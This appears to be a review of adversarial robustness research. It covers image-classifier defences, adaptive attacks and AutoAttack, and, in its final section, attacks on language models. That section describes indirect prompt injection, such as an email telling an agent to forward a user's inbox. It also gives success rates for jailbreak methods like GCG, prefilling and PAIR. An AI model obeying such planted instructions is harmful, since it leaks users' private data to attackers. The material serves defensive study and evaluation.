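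A few studies report almost no loss. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five deepfake detectors on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% attacked images. They scored the detectors by AUC, on which guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. The average was 95.4% without adversarial training and between 94.3% and 95.5% with it. However, on a second collection of videos, attacks succeeded 66% of the time against detectors trained on FGSM attacks, compared with 53% against detectors without adversarial training.

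Across the field, robust models are still usually less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared nearly all of RobustBench's 186 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary photographs. Robust models beat their ordinary counterparts only in rare cases, and by at most 0.4 points. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-10 is 7.9 points. These figures show how much accuracy robust models have lost so far, but not whether a better method would avoid the loss.

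### Two kinds of overfitting

A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In ordinary deep learning, developers can usually train for as long as they like without much harm. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that as adversarial training continues, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training photographs while its robust accuracy on new photographs falls substantially. This happened on four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

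The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer sets some photographs aside, attacks them at intervals during training, and keeps the version of the network that resists the attacks best. Rice and colleagues tried several other standard remedies, and none did significantly better on its own.

The other failure comes from trying to save computation. Training on FGSM attacks needs only one attack step per photograph, so it takes a fraction of the computation of training on PGD attacks. But the network's robust accuracy can suddenly drop to zero, even on the training photographs. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls this "catastrophic overfitting". In one example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came around the 13th pass through the CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD plunged while accuracy under FGSM jumped,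 so a developer who tested only with FGSM would have thought training was going unusually well.

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original photograph, so a network can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or because its loss curves so sharply near each photograph that the gradient there no longer points towards a harmful change. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to the second, known as gradient masking. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it still finds the harmful changes.

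This explanation fits the way the collapse depends on the budget, since one step does almost as well as many when the budget is small. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares plain FGSM training with a repaired one-step method, which builds its attacks under a different measure of size. The robust accuracies are from AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

| Budget (levels out of 255) | Plain FGSM: ordinary accuracy | Plain FGSM: robust accuracy | Repaired method: ordinary accuracy | Repaired method: robust accuracy |
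|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.8% | 74.7% | 89.0% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 87.9% | 61.6% | 85.7% | 62.1% |
| 8 | 84.9% | 0.0% | 79.8% | 42.4% |
| 12 | 80.2% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 32.1% |

The earliest fix was to start each attack from a random point within the budget. In the same comparison, this gave 35.8% robust accuracy at 8 levels, but accuracy fell to zero at 12. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later fixes. One adds a penalty that keeps the gradients at the original and altered photographs similar, and another starts each attack from information saved in earlier rounds. *SORA* (2026) describes a different way to reduce computation, called "free" training, which uses the same gradient computation to attack the photograph and update the weights.

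This faster training does not match the best robustness achieved so far. On RobustBench, the network from *Fast is better than free* has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, about the same as the network of Mądry and colleagues but some 30 points below the current leader.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The RobustBench page for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, as it stood in April 2026, shows where the gains came from:

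| Published | What was new | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Training on PGD attacks | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | The TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A much larger network, with extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
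| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The synthetic images come from diffusion models, image generators that developers train on the original photographs. Most of the progress since 2019 has depended on extra or synthetic images. Among entries for which the leaderboard records neither, the best robust accuracy is 58.09%, only five points above TRADES.

A competing entry, MeanSparse, adds a filtering step to the leading network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack adapted to that step lowered its score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack score and so calls MeanSparse the most robust model.

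The leading network is from 2024, and Bunzel found in July 2026 that RobustBench had no newer model. Research has continued along similar lines. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate training images and also trains the classifier's internal representations to match those of the diffusion model. The paper reports consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) puts noise and a smoothing filter in front of the classifier, but still trains it with TRADES and synthetic images.

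### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading network, investigated whether scale alone could close the remaining gap. They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using seven generator settings to vary image quality. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once. They tested 233 combinations of network and training set.

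They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack from the number of weights N, the number of images D, and the quality of the images. For hypothetical synthetic images as good as real photographs, one of these formulas becomes

L ≈ 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. The last term stays, however large both become. They convert the loss into robust accuracy with a fitted straight line, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. Putting numbers into the two formulas shows how slowly accuracy would rise:

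| Weights | Images | Compute | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 1× | 0.68 | 74.5% |
| 3.16 billion | 1 billion | 100× | 0.60 | 80.8% |
| 31.6 billion | 10 billion | 10,000× | 0.55 | 84.5% |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 0.48 | 89.8% |

The first hundredfold increase in compute would add about six points, and the second would add less than four. The limit of about 90% assumes perfect synthetic images. For one of the best generators used, the constant term is 0.56, which puts the limit closer to 84%.

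Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas imply that a developer with more compute should enlarge the network and the training set at roughly the same rate, and that the previous record-holder was too large for its training set. With the same compute, a network less than a third as large scored 71.59%, compared with the record-holder's 70.69%. But reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times the compute used for their best network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

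People do not score 100% on this test either. AutoAttack fooled the team's best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the research team looked at the altered versions and named the correct class for about 64% of them on average. Assuming they would classify all the other photographs correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. They scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 photographs, so the attack had made the images harder for people too.

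The researchers used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like an object of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%.

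This also bears on the dispute about accuracy. In about 7% of the test photographs, a change of 8 levels was enough to destroy or replace what a person sees. If a classifier keeps the original label for one of these altered photographs, its answer no longer matches what the image shows, much as in the example with the strips.

The match between the human estimate and the predicted limit is suggestive, but both numbers are rough. The human study had only three participants, all from the research team. Its images were designed to fool the network, and people might do worse on images designed to fool people. The predicted limit is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which used one family of networks and one collection of small images. A second formula that fitted the same results gives a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the limit at about 87%. The slow rate of improvement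 is better supported, because the formulas also predicted results for training sets that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used to fit them.

### More classes, larger images and newer networks

CIFAR-100 has photographs the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes instead of ten, and progress there has been slower. The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has 75.22% accuracy on ordinary images and 42.66% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The same method, with the same number of synthetic images, reaches 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

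ImageNet's photographs are larger and come in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on them with half the budget, ε = 4/255. Newer network designs have improved robust accuracy on ImageNet. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record of 38.61% with a Swin transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. By 2024, a larger Swin transformer with the MeanSparse filter had reached 62.12%, with 78.80% accuracy on ordinary photographs, according to Bunzel. The 62.12% figure may be slightly too high, because a stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points.

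The computation required still limits experiments at this size. For its ImageNet tests, *Generalist++* (2025) cut the training attack from ten PGD steps to three. Its method trains separate learners for separate goals, such as ordinary accuracy and robustness, and combines them. On one standard network, it raised ordinary accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy by 0.92 points. These gains are small, but they add to the evidence that improving one kind of accuracy doesn't always reduce the other.

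Very large training sets do not appear to make adversarial training unnecessary. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with one about 13 points lower. By the paper's formula for data, the success rate falls from about 36% with the smallest training set to 23% with the largest. Part of that drop is due to model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

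Their attacks were much less targeted than PGD. They covered photographs with geometric patterns, added noise and blur, or replaced photographs with drawings and other artistic versions, all without using the models' gradients. Resisting such changes is useful, but it is no evidence that a model would withstand an attacker who computes the worst change within a budget.

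## Does this robustness hold against attacks the training did not include?

Adversarial training protects fairly well against new methods of searching for the kind of input change used in training, but much less reliably, and sometimes not at all, against other kinds of change.

If a model scores low under a new attack that stays within the budget the developer tested, the original test was too weak and overstated the model's robustness. If the attack makes a different kind of change, the robustness may be real but limited to the kind of change the developer tested.

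### How a defence can hide its gradients

PGD needs a gradient that points towards a harmful change. A designer can remove that gradient without making the model any more robust.

Suppose a program rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier receives the image. Brightnesses of 118 and 119 both become 112, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the classifier looks robust. But raising the brightness from 118 to 121, which is well within the budget, makes the program round it to 128 instead of 112, so the classifier's input changes by 16 levels.

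Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which defences hide gradients, and an attack for each:

- **Steps with no usable gradient**, such as rounding. The attacker rounds the image as usual, but computes the gradient as if rounding had left it unchanged. This works because the rounded image is close to the original.
- **Randomness**, such as shifting each image at random before classifying it. One gradient then describes only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws.
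- **Very long computations**, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker expresses the image as the output of a simpler function and searches over that function's inputs instead.

They tried these attacks on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out those that came with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. The attacks stayed within the budgets that the defences' designers had chosen, and reduced six of the seven to between 0% and 9% accuracy and the seventh to 55%. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its designers' claims.

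Their paper also lists warning signs that a developer can check for:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero.

### Adaptive attacks on thirteen later defences

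By 2020, nearly all designers of new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, found that these tests had been inadequate, and got around all thirteen defences. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail, but they did not drop any that proved hard to break.

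One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to hide gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs, such as the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at one point is useless a short distance away. Its original evaluation used PGD with 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network that combined this defence with adversarial training.

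Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradients of 20,000 randomly noised copies of the image at each step and following the average. After 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training without the extra defence usually leaves a network with more than 40%, so the defence had made it weaker. PGD had failed to find the harmful changes during training, and the network had not learned to resist them.

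Another of the thirteen defenses tries to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until the classifier gave it the same scores as an ordinary photograph from a different class. The detector then caught only 17% of the attacks, and none when they also averaged over the random noise.

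Neither attack needed new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way designers had tested their defences. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), earlier work by Carlini and Wagner had similarly shown that adaptive attackers could evade each of ten proposed detection methods.

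### AutoAttack

A designer who tests a defence by hand can choose a poor step size or stop too early. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. **Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss.** This version of PGD starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if too few recent steps raised the loss, and goes back to the best image so far.
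2. **Auto-PGD with a rescaled loss**, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
3. **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
4. **Square Attack**, which tries random changes, keeps those that help, and uses no gradients. It may query the model 5,000 times per image.

The rescaled loss deals with overconfident networks. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The usual conversion makes its probability about 0.87. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the answer stays the same, but the probability becomes so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient of the ordinary loss to zero. In its basic form, Croce and Hein's loss is

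−(correct score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

With scores of 5, 3 and 1, this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With scores of 500, 300 and 100 it is still −0.5, so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. These are some of Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8 levels:

| Network | Reported robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, ordinary loss | Auto-PGD, rescaled loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
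|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

The two adversarially trained networks at the top lost about three points each. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB failed completely. The attack without gradients did best there, which is one of the warning signs above. On the last network, Auto-PGD had almost no effect with the ordinary loss but succeeded on every image with the rescaled loss.

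Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

They recommend it as a minimum test, and results on k-Winners-Take-All networks show why a developer should run other tests too. AutoAttack reduced one such network's accuracy to 18.5%, while Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced another's to almost zero. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, therefore also invites evaluations with adaptive attacks. An adapted attack of this kind lowered MeanSparse's score.

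### What newer evaluations add

AutoAttack measures accuracy at a single budget, or maximum size of change to the image, and two models can swap ranks at another budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) instead plot robust accuracy against the size of the change. When they moved away from the leaderboard's usual ℓ2 budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places. They also built sets of attacks that search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image. The attacks in a set share a fixed number of queries. The ℓ2 set with the lowest query limit, 4,000, matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences not used to design the sets, although AutoAttack could use up to 7,566 queries.

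*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several other studies that found weaknesses in methods that had seemed robust under AutoAttack. TRADES can hide gradients under some training settings. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean an image before the classifier receives it. It loses its apparent robustness once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and takes enough random samples. Another attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

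Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own. AI agents have since begun to automate them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of published defences and measured how many they could break without help. In the first version of the study, the best result was 21% of the real defences. In the conference version later that year, a combination of agents broke 37%, and the model Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%. The combination broke 87% of defences written as homework exercises, so messy research code still hindered the agents.

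Those models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably break more defences. *Claudini* (2026) describes an agent pipeline that, by March 2026, had designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. An agent that breaks a defence proves it can be broken, but an agent's failure doesn't prove the defence is secure, because another attacker may still succeed.

### From one kind of change to another

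The robustness gained from adversarial training shrank modestly in these re-evaluations, so the gains are real for the perturbation budgets used in training. How far they extend to other attacks depends on how those attacks differ from the training attacks.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) distinguished attacks that use a new search method from attacks that make a new kind of change to the image. They trained a second network to check a classifier's answers and reject suspicious images. The only attack used in training was PGD, limited to changing each pixel by at most 8 levels. They then attacked the classifier and the checker together and counted how many successful adversarial examples got past the checker.

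| Images | PGD (used in training) | Auto-PGD (new method) | Refined AutoAttack (new method) | ℓ2 attack (new kind of change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The new search methods made almost no difference. An attack that limited the straight-line distance instead of the change per pixel made the checker nearly useless on the first two collections, but was less effective than PGD on the third.

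The sizes of the budgets may explain this. The ℓ2 attack could change an image by a straight-line distance of up to 3.0. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distance of only about 1.7, so the new attack could make much larger changes than any in the training. The same shift to all 27,648 values of a standard STL-10 image gives a distance of about 5.2, which is more than the new attack was allowed. Some of the failure on small images therefore probably comes from the larger budget, not only from the different measure of size.

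Robustness depends on the size of the change, even when the kind of change stays the same. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) used PGD attacks to train a malware detector that converts program files to images and classifies those, then tested it with larger attacks. With their best PGD training method and a false-alarm rate of 2% on harmless programs, a detector trained at 2 levels let through an average of 70% of malware altered by up to 8 levels, compared with 9% for a detector trained at 8 levels.

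They also tested a different kind of attack, MalGuise, which changes the program itself. It redirects some of the program's internal calls through added code that has no effect, so the malware still works. MalGuise needs only the detector's score for each attempt, whereas their PGD attack needs the detector's weights and alters the image without producing a program that runs.

| Attacks used in training | Success rate of PGD | Success rate of MalGuise |
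|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% |
| PGD | As low as 3.2% | No consistent improvement |
| MalGuise | 100% | 3% to 5% |

Training on each attack protected the detector against that attack. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training on PGD often left the detector as easy to fool with MalGuise as before, or slightly easier. Li and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the attacks make changes. PGD alters every pixel a little, while MalGuise alters a few places in the file.

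*MultiRobustBench* (2023), a larger comparison of image models, found a similar result. It tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack, including changes of colour and spatial distortions, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness across these 180 attacks had improved over time, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

An average can hide such a failure. If a model keeps 60% accuracy against each of eight attacks and 5% against a ninth, its average is about 54%, but an attacker who can choose will use the ninth. The worst-case figure depends on which attacks the testers include and how strong those attacks are, so it doesn't directly apply to a setting where the attacker has fewer options.

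### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to put more kinds of attack into the training. If S₁ to S_K are the sets of changes that K kinds of attacker may make, the objective from the last section becomes

min over Θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over k of ( max over δ in Sₖ of L(Θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

For each photograph, the training program runs every kind of attack and trains on the altered copy with the highest loss. A variant trains on the average loss across all the attacks, but this can leave the model weak against one of them.

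Each added attack requires more computation. By the count in the last section, a training step with three kinds of seven-step attack takes at least 3 × 14 + 3 = 45 forward passes, fifteen times as many as an ordinary step.

Training on an attack does not guarantee good protection against it either. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested fifteen models that look for intruders in records of network traffic. Alatawi computed eight attacks on a substitute network, tried them on the fifteen models, and then retrained the models on altered records from all eight. The average success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.25, but very unevenly. After retraining, the rate was 0.03 for FGSM and 0.05 for PGD, compared with 0.39 for CW∞ and 0.44 for ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying a model. Combining several ordinary models, with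 no adversarial training, had lowered the success rate of CW∞ to 0.09.

An ensemble of adversarially trained models did much better, with attacks succeeding only 3% of the time on average. It stopped every attack except ZOO, which still succeeded 27% of the time. But the training had included all eight attacks, and Alatawi computed them on the substitute model rather than the ensemble. The result therefore shows resistance to known attacks by an outsider. It does not show how the ensemble would handle an attack left out of training or an attacker who targets it directly.

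### Updating the model as new attacks appear

A developer can't train on an attack that nobody has invented yet. In continual robust training, the developer starts with a model that resists the known attacks and fine-tunes it whenever a new one appears. This avoids training from scratch each time, but fine-tuning the model on the new attack can make it less resistant to the old ones.

Talluri describes a version by Dai and colleagues (2025) that addresses the forgetting. It adds a penalty to the loss to limit how far an attack can move the model's raw scores for each class. The penalty is small if an attack changes a stop sign's scores from 5 and 3 to 4.8 and 3.1, and large if it changes them to 2 and 6. The penalty does not depend on how the attacker made the change, so some of its benefit may carry over between attacks.

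Dai and colleagues tested more than 100 combinations of attacks and found that the method helped models keep their earlier robustness. According to Talluri, the method gives no guarantee against kinds of attack the training did not cover. The model also stays exposed from the time someone invents a new attack until the developer notices it, reproduces it and finishes the update.

The malware detector's developers already update it every month, so it gives an idea of how much time robustness training adds to each update. An ordinary update took 0.24 hours on one graphics card, and an update with PGD training took between 0.71 and 1.08 hours. Generating MalGuise attacks for the recent programs alone brought the total update time to 0.76 hours. Generating them for the older programs too brought it to 18.40 hours, nearly 77 times as long as an ordinary update.

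### Does a narrow gain still raise the attacker's cost?

Defenders can reply that a defence doesn't have to stop every attack to be useful. If it blocks the easiest attack, attackers have to spend more time, make more attempts or find a more skilled helper, and some will give up.

The malware study supports this when the defender has trained on the attack that criminals would use. Training on MalGuise versions of recent programs cut MalGuise's success rate from 13% to about 5%. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who needed about eight altered programs for one success now needs about 20. Each attempt is slow, and Li and colleagues consider a much larger search impractical for a real attacker. The training takes only about half an hour of extra computation a month and lowers ordinary detection by at most four points.

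Training on the older programs as well lowered the success rate further, to about 3%, but the detector then caught 32 to 44 percentage points less of the unaltered malware, so many criminals would not have needed an attack to evade it. PGD training worked well against PGD but would not have made evasion any harder for a criminal using MalGuise.

An attacker can choose whichever working attack takes the least effort, so blocking one kind makes the attacker's job harder only if every alternative takes more effort. Even a large apparent increase in effort can disappear if an easier attack exists. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on k-Winners-Take-All took about two million gradient computations per image, compared with 20 to 40 in the designers' own PGD tests. But Square Attack, with at most 5,000 queries and no gradients, had already reduced a similar network's accuracy to 20%.

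## Do language models trained on hostile prompts stay robust?

Training on hostile prompts has made language models harder to attack, but attackers who adapt to the training can often still succeed. In 2025, researchers broke all twelve published defences they tested, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The newest models resist attacks much better in their developers' tests, although some of those tests use attacks prepared against older models.

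### What changes when the input is text

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but cannot adjust a token by a similarly small amount. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that the conversion of text into tokens has no gradient, so attackers cannot apply FGSM or PGD to the text directly.

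Attackers can compute gradients for the numbers that represent each token inside the model, and then look for real tokens with a similar effect. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say that one such method, GCG, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that work with ordinary wording.

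Text also has no useful equivalent of the perturbation budget. A change of 8 brightness levels almost always leaves a stop sign looking like a stop sign. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while completely rewriting a request can leave its meaning the same. A limit on the number of changed words would allow the first change and forbid the second. Developers therefore can't write down the set S of allowed changes that the adversarial training objective requires.

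Hostile text can also come from someone other than the user. Many language models now work as agents, using tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks. An agent reads text that its user did not write, and an attacker can put instructions in it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise new emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

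Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, write the attacker's aim as

x*_adv = arg max over x_adv of E[ A( M(x_user, d_priv, x_adv), d_priv ) ]

- x_user is the user's request, and d_priv is the private data in the conversation. The attacker does not know the private data.
- x_adv is the hostile text that the attacker plants.
- M is the model, and its output may include a command to a tool.
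- A is 1 if the output contains a command that sends the private data to the attacker, and 0 otherwise.
- E is the average over the requests and private data that the attacker expects users to have.

If an attacker tries one email on 1,000 invented inboxes and the data leaks from 700 of them, the email scores 0.7. The attacker can then send the same email to any number of real people. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced highly successful attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10.

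Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve this problem, because "forward this email" is an ordinary instruction. Shi and colleagues also found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack.

### Training on generated attacks

The closest equivalent to adversarial training on images is to generate hostile text and fine-tune the model to respond to it correctly. Shi and colleagues built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

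1. Create many realistic conversations that involve different tools, tasks and invented private data.
2. Run several automated attackers against the model, and insert the hostile texts that work into those conversations.
3. For each successful attack, generate a response that carries out the user's request and ignores the planted instruction. Discard any response that still follows the attacker.

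Google then fine-tuned the model on these conversations and responses. It also used reinforcement learning, which does not need step 3. In this method, the model produces its own responses and the training program rewards the good ones.

Generating new attacks at every training step, as Mądry and colleagues did with images, takes a lot of computation with text. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues compared several ways to make a small model refuse harmful requests. A method that generates GCG attacks for training took 6,558 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, which uses only fixed examples of requests and refusals.

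### Training on perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training reduces that computation by attacking the model's activations instead of the prompt's words. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. They can change by tiny amounts, so PGD works on them.

Sheshadri and colleagues divide the model into two functions. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second, g, turns the activations into probabilities for the response. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

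min over θ of max over δ of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ], with ‖δ‖₂ < 6

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the loss, δ is the change to the activations, y is a safe response and ỹ is a harmful one. Training goes as follows:

1. Take a harmful request, together with a refusal and a harmful response prepared in advance.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use PGD to find a change δ that makes the refusal less likely and the harmful response more likely.
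3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights so that the model refuses anyway.
4. Mix in ordinary conversations, so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities or start refusing everything.

Suppose a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful response 0.05. The expression in brackets is then 0.11 − 3.00 = −2.89. If δ changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, the expression rises to 1.20 − 0.51 = 0.69, and step 3 adjusts the weights to lower it.

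A real attacker can only type text, not change a model's activations directly. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that activations represent more abstract features than words do, so training at that level may remove the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour. If so, it should also protect against prompts the model was not trained on.

They tested this on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The last column adds perturbations of the token representations and of four later layers to refusal training:

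| Attack | Success before training | After refusal training | With perturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (attacker supplies the start of the response) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (automated search for tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
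| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The method took nine times as much computation as refusal training. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

These were standard attacks, and Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the trained model. The rates are also uncertain, because the researchers used another language model to classify each attack as a success or failure. When they checked the results, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks counted as successes may have been failures, so the true rates may be lower than those in the table.

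### Training a model to rank instructions by source

A developer can also train a model to consider who gave an instruction. Chat systems mark each piece of text with its source. The company that runs the model usually ranks highest, followed by the developer of the app, then the user, and finally documents and web pages, which should have no authority at all. Training can teach this ranking in four steps:

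1. Write a conversation in which instructions from two sources conflict. A developer might tell a tutoring app not to give away answers, for instance, and a student might ask for one.
2. Have an automated attacker reword the lower-ranked instruction until the model obeys it.
3. Reward the model for following the higher-ranked instruction.
4. Check that it still carries out lower-ranked requests that conflict with nothing.

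This training relies on the model correctly recognising where each piece of text came from. The model does not need to spot suspicious language, because a polite, plausible email has no more authority than a threatening one.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini in this way. On its internal tests, the model's score on conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and its score on conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86.

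OpenAI reported no loss of capability, and the model's science and mathematics scores held up. However, its win rate in chat against an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for how much people or graders preferred its responses fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested whether defences of these and other kinds could withstand adaptive attacks. They used four kinds of attacker:

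- **Gradient attackers** compute which tokens would most help the attack.
- **Reinforcement-learning attackers** are language models that write hostile text and learn from how well it works.
- **Search attackers** keep the most successful texts and have a language model produce variations of them.
- **Human attackers** were the more than 500 people who took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers picked the automated attack they thought most likely to work.

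| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
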